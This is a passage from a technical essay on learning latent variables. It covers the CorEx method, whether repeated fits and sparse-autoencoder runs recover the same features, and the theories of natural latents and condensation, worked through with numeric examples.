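John Wentworth replied that the local, causal structure of the universe gives a strongly preferred way to divide it up. It would make no sense, for example, to define variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, and an agent's senses don't normally mix them either. Each patch can still be described in different ways, but Wentworth argues that this is harmless because the choice of description doesn't change the information in the patch.

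One critic was not persuaded. It seems reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, even though the centre of mass depends on every particle. Many small changes of description, each involving only a few neighbouring variables, can also add up to a change that involves distant ones.

Wentworth's reply works better for some choices than for others. Recoding a single variable without losing information leaves total correlation unchanged, as the reply requires. But locality doesn't determine how large each patch should be. Doubling the resolution of a 784-pixel image in both directions gives it 3,136 pixels. This raises the factor n − 1 from 783 to 3,135 for a feature that every pixel reveals, but doesn't change it for a feature described in two words of the caption. Locality also gives little guidance on how many statements psychologists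 should write about each trait in a questionnaire.

Whether a relation looks synergistic can also depend on the variables chosen. Ver Steeg, Brekelmans and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy, in which "grue" things are green by day and blue at night, and "bleen" things are blue by day and green at night. To predict an object's present colour in these terms, we need to know both whether it is grue or bleen and whether it is day or night. Neither fact helps alone, just as with exclusive-or. In ordinary language, "green" is enough. But "grue" would be more convenient for people who had to avoid a poisonous jellyfish that was green by day and blue at night.

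Ver Steeg and colleagues therefore propose choosing latents with as little synergy as possible, so that each is informative about the data by itself. They tested this on images of three-letter words made from handwritten letters. Each position had eight possible letters, giving 512 combinations, but they trained only on the 149 that are English words, which made the letters dependent. Their method separated the letters correctly, while methods that look for independent latents failed.

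This approach is a principled way to choose among latents, but it starts from a given set of observed variables, here pixels. Researchers disagree on how to measure synergy, and Ver Steeg and colleagues chose their measure partly because it was practical to compute. Their network also predicts each pixel by adding up the separate evidence from each latent. It can't predict the third exclusive-or coin from latents for the first two, because neither latent alone is evidence about that coin, so it would need another latent for the third.

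### Objects that move

In the word images, the first letter always appeared on the left, so a latent could detect it from the same pixels. CorEx relies on this regularity because it applies the same relations between variables and latents to every sample. But an object can appear in different pixels from one image to the next, and an idea can be expressed in different words.

Thane Ruthenis illustrates the problem in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* with a glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. A glider is a pattern of five switched-on cells that changes shape as it moves and returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. People see one object crossing the grid, but the cells that make it up keep changing.

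An example on a 100 by 100 grid whose opposite edges join up shows how this affects the CorEx score. Each sample contains one of two shapes, with equal probability, at a random position. One is a glider, always at the same point in its cycle, and the other is the R-pentomino, a different pattern of five live cells. Because the position is random, every cell has the same 5 in 10,000 chance of being alive whichever shape appears. The information about the shape is therefore synergistic, since no single cell provides any of it but the whole grid provides all of it. A latent that records only the shape scores 0 − 1 = −1.

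A more powerful encoder, such as a neural network, could easily recognise the shape, but this would not change the score. The score depends on how the latent relates to each cell, which is the same however the network computes the latent.

The score changes once we know the position. If we crop each sample to the three-by-three block that contains the shape, the glider and the R-pentomino differ in six of the nine cells. Each of those six reveals the shape, so the same latent now scores (6 − 1) × 1 = 5 bits. One reply to Ruthenis similarly suggests letting some variables control which others are relevant, so that a glider's position determines which cells to examine for its shape. But the method must find the position first, which is harder when a scene contains many overlapping objects.

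Convolutional neural networks offer a partial remedy. They apply the same small detector at every position in an image, so a network that learns to recognise a dog on the left can also recognise one on the right. Without this sharing, CorEx would have to learn a separate glider detector for each of the 10,000 positions, and a glider would appear at any given position in only about one sample in 10,000. Ver Steeg and Galstyan expected CorEx to do relatively poorly on images unless someone built in assumptions of this kind. But the designer must then know in advance which changes to ignore. Ordinary convolution handles shifts in position but not arbitrary rotations, and it has no obvious equivalent for a table of survey answers.

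Many of Ruthenis's other examples involve more than a shift, because the structure itself changes from one sample to the next. A dog remains the same dog as the number of its cells changes. Someone can learn of the same event through their eyes, a video or a newspaper article, and the next issue of the newspaper describes different events with the same kinds of marks on paper. Methods for learning structure usually assume that the structure stays fixed across many samples.

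Another reply to Ruthenis suggests first selecting cells that stand out, such as those that changed during a thousand steps. In an otherwise empty grid, this would reveal the glider's trail. Finding the glider within the trail, or separating several trails, would require further analysis.

Ruthenis wants a more general method that would keep transforming the data in different ways until a familiar pattern appeared. Knowledge of which abstractions tend to occur together would guide the search. For example, after finding a dog, the method would look for an owner. Ruthenis concedes that this is impossible for arbitrary data, since some transformation can turn almost anything into anything else, but hopes the real world is simple enough to narrow the search. There is no worked-out algorithm yet, and Ruthenis is offering bounties for help formalising the idea.

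## Whether repeated fits recover the same latents

CorEx would fail on synergy and moving objects even with unlimited data and a perfect search. Real fits have limited data and an imperfect search, so a second fit may also produce different latents. A person who had worked out what each latent in the first fit means would then have to interpret the new ones.

### Why two fits can disagree

One cause is the random start, which determines the local optimum that the updates reach. The usual remedy is to keep the best of several runs, which works well for a single latent. If one run in three reaches the best solution, ten runs will include it 98% of the time. This works less well for a model with many latents, because the run with the best overall score can still miss latents that other runs find. Suppose there are 200 latents to find, and each run has an independent 90% chance of finding each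 one. A typical run finds 180 and the best of ten finds about 186, but two such best runs would have fewer than 175 in common.

Sampling noise is a separate source of error, which only a fit to a different sample of people can reveal. Suppose a survey statement has a correlation of 0.26 with one latent and 0.23 with another, and the two latents are unrelated. In about a third of samples of 400 people, the statement will correlate more strongly with the second latent, and every run on such a sample will tend to repeat the mistake. With 10,000 people, the chance falls to about 2%.

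The latents also depend on the user's settings. Liao and Zhao describe CorEx as sensitive to both its starting point and the number of topics, and they select the best run by its total correlation. Riedel and colleagues also used total correlation to settle on 25 latents. A fixed rule makes the choice repeatable, but the latents may still depend heavily on that choice. It is harmless if a larger model splits a latent for banks into two kinds of bank, because the old latent can be recovered from the new ones. It is more worrying if the larger model forms new groups from parts of several old ones.

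Finally, several different latents may share the top score. With only two noisy coins, a copy of either coin ties with the hidden coin for the top score, so one run might copy the first coin and another the second. The mutual information between those two latents would be only 0.32 bits out of a possible 1, and more data would not make them more alike.

### How errors pass up the hierarchy

Each layer is fitted to the labels from the layer below, so it inherits their errors. In the earlier two-layer example, the hidden coins A and B match 90% of the time and share 0.53 bits. If the first layer gets each coin wrong 10% of the time, independently, its labels share only 0.20 bits. The second layer is then fitted to a weaker pattern in the same number of rows, so sampling noise affects it more, and its own errors carry over to the third.

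A grouping error can also move a latent to a different layer. In the earlier example of six matching coins, a run that splits the coins between two latents needs a second-layer latent to join them, while a better run has that latent in its first layer. Therefore, a comparison of hierarchies should look for matches across layers, and a latent's layer is an unreliable guide to how abstract it is.

Higher latents can fail to recur in more ways because each depends on several latents below it. If a second-layer latent joins four first-layer latents, and each of those independently recurs in 90% of runs, all four will recur in about 66% of runs.

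### What researchers have measured for CorEx

The developers have long known about the problem. Ver Steeg and Pereyra included a setting in the original program, *corex.py*, for repeating the fit and keeping the result with the highest total correlation. They called this "a good thing to do" but had not yet implemented it. The later *Bio CorEx* program has a working version, and the text program's documentation, *python corextopic*, gives the same advice. None of this advice includes checking whether the selected latents also appeared in the other runs.

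Pepke and Ver Steeg compared the gene groups from different runs on the ovarian tumours. They warn that a new run may not find the same groups because the space of possible groupings is complex. However, groups that explained a lot of total correlation per gene were very likely to recur. They also found that Bayesian smoothing made the weaker groups more reproducible, though they note that it may suppress some weak but real signals. This improvement is hard to interpret, because smoothing could help runs agree by removing either chance patterns or faint real ones that only some runs would have found.

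This brief comparison seems to be the closest thing to a published stability study of CorEx. Riedel and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples (random samples drawn with replacement from the original data), but they used them to repeat the later regressions, not the CorEx fit. Dawood and colleagues applied their breast cancer latents to new patients, which tests whether the relations between latents and genes still hold, but not whether a new fit to those patients would find the same latents.

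Researchers could test whether repeated fits recover the same latents by setting aside a fifth of the rows in a public data set, such as the Big Five survey, and fitting CorEx to the rest from 50 random starts. They would then label the held-out rows with every fitted model. For each latent in one run, they would find the latent in each other run that shares the most information with it, divide that information by the larger of the two latents' entropies, and count how often the result exceeds a threshold such as 0.7. For latents that split people into equal halves, 0.7 corresponds to agreement on about 95% of people. Dividing by entropy matters for text, where a latent that is on in 1% of posts has an entropy of only 0.08 bits and can't share more information than that with any other latent.

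Repeating the test on separate halves of the data would add the effect of sampling noise, and repeating it with more or fewer latents would show the effect of the settings. Running it on scrambled data would show how much agreement arises by chance. Researchers should also compare the best run from each of several batches of ten, since the developers advise using the program that way. Nobody did this for the tumours, possibly because of the cost, as each run took about two days on a rented server. The survey has only fifty variables, so repeated runs would cost far less.

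### When the data determine the latents

If several sets of latents fit the data equally well, repeated fits can recover different sets, however thorough the search. Latents are identifiable when the data and the assumptions leave only one possible set, apart from relabelling. Methods for learning latent trees guarantee this only under assumptions, usually that the data come from a tree, that each latent has at least three neighbours, and that linked variables are dependent but don't determine each other.

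The noisy coins show why three neighbours matter. For fair coins, an error rate of 10% corresponds to a correlation of 0.8 with the hidden coin. Two visible coins then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If we see only two coins, we know the product but not the factors, which could also be 1 and 0.64. A third coin gives three equations for three unknowns. The first coin's correlation with the hidden coin, ρ₁, satisfies

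ρ₁² = r₁₂ r₁₃ / r₂₃ = 0.64 × 0.64 / 0.64 = 0.64

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first two visible coins, and so on. So ρ₁ is 0.8, or −0.8 if we swap the hidden coin's labels. With more data, the estimates of the three correlations improve and the answer settles down.

Continuous latents are harder to recover consistently. Suppose a neural version of CorEx learns two independent Gaussian latents with the same amount of noise in each. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and Gaussian, and a decoder can convert them back to the original latents, so both pairs get exactly the same CorEx score. But if the original latents represented a face's lighting and expression, each new latent would mix the two.

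Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that any set of two or more independent continuous latents can be replaced by infinitely many other sets that produce the same data distribution. The latents in each of these sets are also independent, but they each depend on all the original ones. Unsupervised learning therefore cannot separate the true factors without further assumptions about the model and the data. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method.

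The theorem still allows for assumptions that help identify the latents. Linear CorEx prefers models in which each variable has one parent, so in the Gaussian example it favors the original latents over the rotated ones, because after the rotation each variable would depend on both latents. Restricting a latent to two values also rules out most ways of mixing. Extra information can also help. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) proved that one can recover the latents, up to simple transformations, if an additional observed variable, such as a label or the time of each measurement, changes their distributions in enough different ways. Standard CorEx ignores the order of the rows, so it does not use one possible source of this information.

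### What a sample can reveal about total correlation

Keeping the highest-scoring run makes sense only if the data allow a reliable estimate of the score. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2020), David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved a limit on such estimates. No method that works for every distribution can guarantee with high confidence that mutual information exceeds a small multiple of the logarithm of the number of samples.

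Suppose two variables always match, and a sample of 1,000 pairs contains no repeated values. If the variables had a million equally likely values, this would happen about 61% of the time, and the mutual information would be about 20 bits. If they had vastly more values, the sample would look the same, but the mutual information could be 1,000 bits. A reliable lower bound estimated from this sample therefore can't be much higher than 20 bits.

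CorEx avoids most of this difficulty because it does not have to estimate any single large quantity. With two-valued latents, the information between one latent and one variable is at most 1 bit, and Ver Steeg and Galstyan note that the error in a one-variable marginal shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. Many small terms can then add up to a bound of hundreds of bits. However, the terms should be estimated on held-out rows, because fitting inflates them.

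It is also hard to tell how much dependence the latents have missed. Suppose 1,000 people answer 300 yes-or-no questions, the answers to each question split evenly, and no two people give the same full set of answers. The answers might be independent, with a total correlation of zero. Or each person might have one of a million equally common patterns of answers, from a fixed set originally chosen at random. The joint entropy would then be only about 20 bits, and the total correlation about 280 bits. The two samples would look much the same. If CorEx found almost no dependence in either, a user couldn't tell whether it had missed any.

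The problem also arises outside that contrived example. The upper bound on total correlation is loose for noisy data, so users can tell which of their runs explains the most dependence but not how close that run comes to explaining all of it.

### Sparse autoencoders as a comparison

Researchers have studied stability much more thoroughly for sparse autoencoders, which one of the topic methods above used to extract a language model's features. Each feature is a direction in the network's activity, and adding up the few active features approximately reconstructs that activity. Like CorEx, a sparse autoencoder starts from random values and has many local optima. But it doesn't maximise explained total correlation, so its results aren't direct evidence about CorEx.

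In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired features across runs twice, once by the directions used to detect features and once by those used for reconstruction, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one run appeared in none of the others.

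Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. An older design that penalises the total strength of the active features was more stable than TopK, a popular design that keeps a fixed number of features active. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features the network truly uses.

Features that don't recur across runs can still be interpretable. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature would be active, but the feature paired with it in the other run was almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.10. On average, features found in more runs had better descriptions. Still, a successful test of a label is evidence only about that particular fit.

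In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a similar one. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because they used a different model, dictionary size and matching rule.

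Removing the stable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words more often (39%, against 11% for stable features), while stable features more often tracked phrases or broader meanings.

Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the network's activity in every run, so they were not just noise. Each run divided that region differently. The rotated Gaussian latents behave in the same way, since rotation changes each latent but not the space the pair spans. In such cases, it may be better to interpret the whole region than to name each feature. For CorEx, this suggests checking whether a group of latents from one run can jointly predict a group from another, even when no two latents match.

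Repeated fits can learn the same dictionary and still describe the data differently. Suppose a dictionary includes the feature directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The point (1, 2) is one unit of the first plus two of the second, or one unit of the second plus one of the third. Both descriptions are exact and use two features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that this ambiguity can persist even when the dictionary is fixed. It also gives conditions that nearly remove the ambiguity, including that features active together are sufficiently distinct and that no two features always appear together. A test of CorEx should therefore compare the labels each run gives to people or documents, as well as the variables grouped under each latent.

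Several recent methods improve stability across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs and built new autoencoders from the ones that recurred most often, with little loss of reconstruction quality. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that features are more consistent when a constraint ties the direction used to detect each feature to the one used to reconstruct it.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the encoder, which estimates all the feature strengths in one pass. On an artificial data set with 3,072 known features, a standard autoencoder learned the features almost perfectly, but its estimated strengths had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Optimising the strengths separately for each input raised this to 0.98. Their method therefore does this throughout training. On real vision and language models, it raised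 agreement between seeds by 17.6% for the dictionary and 35.9% for the strengths, relative to the average of six kinds of autoencoder.

Their artificial data also provide evidence that stability is a sign of accuracy. Across methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true features and at 0.99 with recovery of their strengths. But those data were sums of a few features from a fixed dictionary, as the methods assume. If that assumption is wrong, runs could all produce the same misleading answer. For example, the newsgroup latents that detected authors' signatures might well recur in every run, because the signatures were so repetitive.

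Runs can also agree simply because they start from the same initial values. Archetypal sparse autoencoders, which build their features from real data points, had seemed unusually stable. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that comparing runs could not establish this stability because they all started from the same dictionary. It proposes measuring the distance between runs throughout training, since runs that converge should start far apart and move closer together. Similarly, fixing the seed in the original CorEx program makes its results repeatable but does not show whether another seed would find the same latents.

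In the GPT-2 study, unstable features were rarer than stable ones, active at 0.18% of word positions on average compared with 0.44%. CorEx may show a similar pattern, because Pepke and Ver Steeg found that groups with more total correlation per gene recur more reliably, and rare events contribute little total correlation. A latent for a rare but dangerous event may therefore be among the least likely to reappear in the next fit.

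## When two learners must share a latent: natural latents and condensation

Refitting one program many times can't show that a different learner would find the same latents, and nobody can run every possible learner on the same data. Two recent theories instead address what must be true of a latent for every other learner to have it too. John Wentworth and David Lorell call such latents natural. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the idea to collections of latents, each of which concerns only some of the variables.

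### Two agents with the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to some observed variables but may use different latents to explain them. Alice's latent U and Bob's latent V each explain all the dependence among the variables. When can Alice be sure that U is a function of V, so that anyone who knew V could work out U?

Alice often can't be sure that Bob's latent matches hers. With two noisy coins, Alice's latent U might copy the first coin and Bob's latent V the second. Each latent explains all the dependence between the coins, but knowing V still leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about U.

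In practice, learners seem to agree more than this. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have singled out most of the possible meanings. They add that people can interpret many features in AI models, and that engineers can often merge parts of separately trained networks. These observations make shared concepts plausible, but they don't show which concepts different learners will share.

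Wentworth and Lorell's answer combines two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Both agents' latents already satisfy mediation, which means that the observed variables are independent given the latent. Redundancy, as their 2025 paper defines it, means that each observed variable alone determines the latent. Any small patch in a photograph of a red bicycle reveals the bicycle's colour, so the colour is redundant across patches. The colour may not mediate between the patches, because they also share the lighting. The temperature of a gas satisfies both conditions for chunks of the gas that are far apart, so it is a natural latent.

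### The translation theorem

Suppose V satisfies mediation and U satisfies redundancy over two variables, X₁ and X₂. V must contain anything the two variables have in common, or they would still be dependent given V. U can be worked out from either variable alone, so it is something they have in common, and V must contain it.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* turns this argument into a short proof that also covers approximate cases. Let the mediation error I(X₁;X₂|V) be at most ε_med, and let H(U|X₁) and H(U|X₂) each be at most ε_red. Bob's remaining uncertainty about U splits into two parts:

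H(U|V) = I(U;X₁|V) + H(U|V,X₁)

The second part is at most ε_red, because X₁ nearly determines U. The first part can only grow if we put X₂ alongside U, so

I(U;X₁|V) ≤ I(X₂;X₁|V) + I(U;X₁|V,X₂) ≤ ε_med + ε_red

Together these give H(U|V) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red. If the errors are zero, V determines U exactly.

If U also mediates, it is natural, and every other latent that mediates contains all the information in U. Two natural latents over the same variables therefore determine each other and differ only in how their values are labelled. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to choose concepts that will survive a change of theory, as long as the new theory still explains the dependence between the same observations.

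The theorem also has a converse: no weaker conditions would give Alice a guarantee that holds whatever latent Bob uses. Bob could use X₁ itself, since a copy of either variable explains all the dependence between the two, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could equally use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

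But real learners are limited in which latents they can use. If both agents in the example of the three noisy coins must use a two-valued latent that explains all the dependence, Kruskal's condition implies that each agent's latent relates to the coins exactly as the hidden coin does. Yet the hidden coin isn't a natural latent, because a single visible coin leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Learners with similar limits on memory or computation may therefore share many latents that fail Wentworth and Lorell's test.

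The guarantee is only that some function turns V into U. Finding that function may be hard, and Wentworth and Lorell note that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. But only the latent we want to translate has to be redundant. If a concept that people care about is redundant across some observations, and an AI system's latent explains all the dependence among them, the AI's latent determines the concept even if it contains much else. The main obstacle to using this, raised in a discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, is that people often care about things that ordinary sensor data don't determine.

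### How often natural latents exist

An exact natural latent of two variables X₁ and X₂ requires that some function of X₁ always equal some function of X₂ (redundancy), and that the variables be independent given that common value (mediation). *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects these requirements to two older measures. Gács–Körner common information, the entropy of the largest variable that both X₁ and X₂ determine, corresponds to redundancy, and Wyner's common information corresponds to mediation. An exact natural latent exists only when the two measures are equal, and for most distributions they are not.

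Two fair coins that always match have 1 bit of both Gács–Körner and Wyner common information. If the coins differ just 1% of the time, nothing about one can be determined with certainty from the other, so the Gács–Körner measure drops to 0, while Wyner's is still 0.99 bits. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) therefore describes exact natural latents as "measure-zero objects". A copy of the first coin is still a good approximate natural latent, because it mediates perfectly between the coins and only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it remain once the second coin is known.

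Wentworth and Lorell work through a larger case. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 tosses. The tosses are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. By the theorem, the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

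With many variables, a latent is strongly redundant if it can be recovered from any one variable alone, and weakly redundant if it can be recovered from the rest when any one variable is left out. If someone rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times, the bias is weakly but not strongly redundant, because any 999 rolls give almost the same estimate of it as all 1,000, while a single roll gives little information about it.

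Grouping the variables can close this gap. Suppose we have thirty noisy coins instead of three. Any single coin still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the hidden one. If we split the thirty into two groups of fifteen and treat each group as one variable, either group leaves only about 0.0002 bits. Grouping alone has made the hidden coin an excellent natural latent. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the data, so the earlier problem of choosing the variables remains.

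Grouping variables by time can also work. Wentworth and Lorell consider systems in which some quantity almost never changes while everything else is soon scrambled. That quantity is an approximate natural latent between an early state and a much later one.

### When the agents' predictions differ

The error bound covers imperfect mediation and imperfect redundancy, but it assumes that the agents make identical predictions. Wentworth and Lorell had already shown in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that this assumption matters.

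Their example is a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, but allows a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that the two are unrelated. Bob assigns the same two possibilities the opposite probabilities. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because the input and output are almost independent in his model. Both latents are natural to within about a billionth of a bit. Yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agents' predictions is only about 50 bits, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to bring one agent to the other's view.

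The latents can differ greatly even when the divergence is far below 50 bits. Suppose the channel is switched on only one time in a thousand, and anyone can see from either end when it is off. The divergence falls to 0.05 bits, while the latents still differ by 1,000 bits on average. This answers the objection that 50 bits is a lot of evidence, like seeing fifty heads in a row from a coin believed to be fair.

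A commenter on the post argued that such jumps may be reasonable, because a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly change a scientist's whole picture of a system. Another reply was that people and AI systems probably don't disagree in this particular way. That may be true, but it is an added assumption about learners and doesn't follow from the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell partly fixed the problem with a different latent, built by resampling. The agents still disagree about how likely each of its values is, but roughly agree on what each value implies about the data. The general bound for this latent gets worse as the number of variables grows.

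### A failed proof and its replacement

A second difficulty is that no observed variable can determine the value of a latent that includes some randomness, like the random draw that mimics the hidden coin. We can still require each variable to provide as much information about the latent as all the data do, so that I(X;Y|Xᵢ) = 0. This stochastic version of redundancy gives a weaker guarantee of translation than the deterministic version.

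Wentworth and Lorell built their 2025 paper around deterministic latents because they believed they had proved that an approximate deterministic natural latent exists wherever an approximate stochastic one does. Their argument, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), relied on the claim in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) that redrawing a redundant latent using only one of the variables increases its error at most ninefold.

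Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and then others in which it grew by an unbounded factor. The proof scaled down certain probabilities and used an approximation that holds when two distributions are nearly equal. Scaling shrinks both probabilities together, so their ratio never approaches 1 and the approximation never becomes accurate. Wentworth and Lorell thought there was a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal "for a pretty big chunk of our theory". The translation theorem still holds because its proof doesn't use this step.

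A year later, Lorell repaired the larger claim in *Redux* (Lorell, 2026). With the help of language models and the proof checker Lean, he proved that for any two variables, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic latent. Total error is the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. Others soon reduced the constant to 96 and showed that it can't be lower than 1.948. Another contributor proved versions for any number of variables, with both weak and strong redundancy.

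The size of the constant matters in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a constant of 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 0.96 bits, a bound that is useless when the latent has only two values. A constant of 2 would guarantee at most 0.02 bits, and numerical searches suggest that the true constant is close to 2. The Lean proof gives little insight into why the result holds, and it is so convoluted that Lorell declined to write it out in prose.

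A deterministic latent cannot always match a stochastic latent's mediation error exactly while keeping the redundancy error within a constant factor. Take two noisy coins and a stochastic latent that reveals the first coin 10% of the time and is otherwise blank. It explains a tenth of the dependence, with a tenth of the redundancy error of a full copy. The only deterministic latent with a smaller redundancy error than a copy of one coin is a constant, which explains nothing. A deterministic latent that explains at least as much as the stochastic one must therefore have at least ten times its redundancy error, and this factor grows without limit as the stochastic latent is blank more often.

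### What CorEx rewards

These conditions connect directly to the CorEx objective. The mediation error of a latent Y is TC(X|Y), the dependence that CorEx leaves unexplained. To bring in redundancy, split the information that all the data carry about Y into what Xᵢ carries and what the rest add:

I(X;Y) = I(Xᵢ;Y) + I(X;Y|Xᵢ)

The last term is the redundancy error for Xᵢ in its stochastic form. Adding up this equation over all n variables and substituting it into the formula for explained total correlation gives

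TC(X;Y) = (n − 1) I(X;Y) − Σ I(X;Y|Xᵢ)

CorEx's objective therefore subtracts a penalty for every failure of redundancy, but it also adds n − 1 bits for each bit of information the latent carries about X, so enough added information can outweigh the penalty. If Y is an exact natural latent, both kinds of error are zero and I(X;Y) must equal TC(X)/(n − 1). For example, three fair coins that always land the same way have a total correlation of 2 bits, and their natural latent carries 1 bit.

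The table applies this to the three noisy coins.

| Latent | I(X;Y) | Mediation error | Redundancy error per coin | All errors added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Majority vote | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 1.35 |
| Random draw that mimics the hidden coin | 0.86 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Copy of all three coins | 2.27 | 0 | 1.27 | 3.81 |

The majority vote explains almost all the dependence, but any one coin leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty about it, so the vote is far from natural. A constant explains none of the dependence, yet it is closer to natural by total error. The copy shows how CorEx trades redundancy error for information. It carries 1.27 bits more information than the vote, which raises its CorEx score by 2.54 bits, but its extra redundancy error lowers the score by 2.50 bits, for a net gain of 0.04. If each visible coin were wrong only 1% of the time, the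 vote's total error would be 0.24 bits and the constant's would be 1.76, so a latent with a high CorEx score would also be close to natural.

The two standards also agree when the latent's entropy is fixed. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* shows that both kinds of error are then smallest when Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) is largest. For a latent that is a function of the data, the CorEx score is this sum minus the latent's entropy, so the latent with the highest score also has the smallest errors. Among two-valued functions of the noisy coins that take each value half the time, the majority vote is the most natural. It is still not a good natural latent, because these coins don't have one.

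When a latent can grow, its CorEx score can rise even as its redundancy error gets worse. Suppose we add to a latent one bit that only two variables in a hundred reveal. The score rises by 99 − 98 = 1 bit, but the other 98 variables now each have one bit of redundancy error. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a fact about only two variables is still worth recording. It is better to keep track of which variables each latent is about than to require the other 98 to reveal that fact.

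One could test whether a fitted CorEx latent is natural by splitting its group of variables in half and checking how well each half predicts the label. The gene, survey and text studies didn't include this test. For a trait such as extraversion, half of the relevant statements might well be enough to predict the label, although one statement would not.

### Condensation

Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) gives every latent a scope, the set of variables it helps to reconstruct. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025), a review of the theory, compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with at least one of the relevant tags, and the aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. Facts that several answers share should therefore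 go in a notebook of their own, so that the clerk doesn't fetch them twice, and facts that an answer doesn't need should be kept out of the notebooks tagged for that question.

In the mathematical version, a question is a set Q of observed variables. The latents must allow an exact reconstruction of each variable from those whose scope includes it. The conditioned score for Q is

Σ H(Y_A | all latents with a scope strictly larger than A and containing it)

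where the sum covers each latent Y_A whose scope A overlaps Q. The conditioning allows for the fact that whoever fetches a specialised notebook also fetches the more general ones above it. The score can never be less than H(X_Q), the joint entropy of the variables in the question. If it equals that entropy for every question, the condensation is perfect.

Suppose four people work in the same city, which is either in the north or the south. The first two belong to one team and the last two to another, and each team works either days or nights. Each person also has a locker with an odd or even number. These facts are independent, and both options for each are equally likely. Each person's badge records the city's location, the team's shift and whether the locker number is odd or even, so it holds 3 bits. The four badges hold 12 bits separately but only 7 jointly, so their total correlation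 is 5 bits.

We could store each badge whole. We could also put the city and both shifts into a single shared latent and store the lockers separately. Or we could store each fact separately, with the city used for all four badges, each shift for two, and each locker for one. The table shows how many bits each scheme uses.

| Question | Joint entropy | Badges stored whole | One shared latent | One scope per fact |
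|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badge 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Badges 1 and 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Badges 1 and 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| All four badges | 7 | 12 | 7 | 7 |

Only the last scheme is perfect. For the question about all four badges, it saves 5 bits compared with storing each badge whole, which is exactly the total correlation. The single shared latent saves just as much on that question, and only questions about fewer badges show that it mixes facts that should be stored separately.

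The four badges have no strong natural latent. Each badge reveals the city, but the city alone doesn't explain why teammates have the same shift. The city and both shifts do explain it, but no single badge reveals both shifts. Any three badges do, so this combination is a weak natural latent. Condensation describes the same data with several latent variables instead of one.

### Natural latents as a special case

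A natural latent corresponds to the simplest kind of condensation, with one latent Y shared by all the variables and a private latent for each variable's remaining information. Describing one variable through its latents then takes H(Y) + H(Xᵢ|Y) bits, which exceeds H(Xᵢ) by H(Y|Xᵢ), the redundancy error. If Y is a function of the data, describing all the variables this way takes TC(X|Y) more bits than their joint entropy, and this excess is the mediation error. The condensation is perfect if both errors are zero. For the noisy coins and the majority vote, the excess is 0.44 bits for one coin and 0.04 bits for all three.

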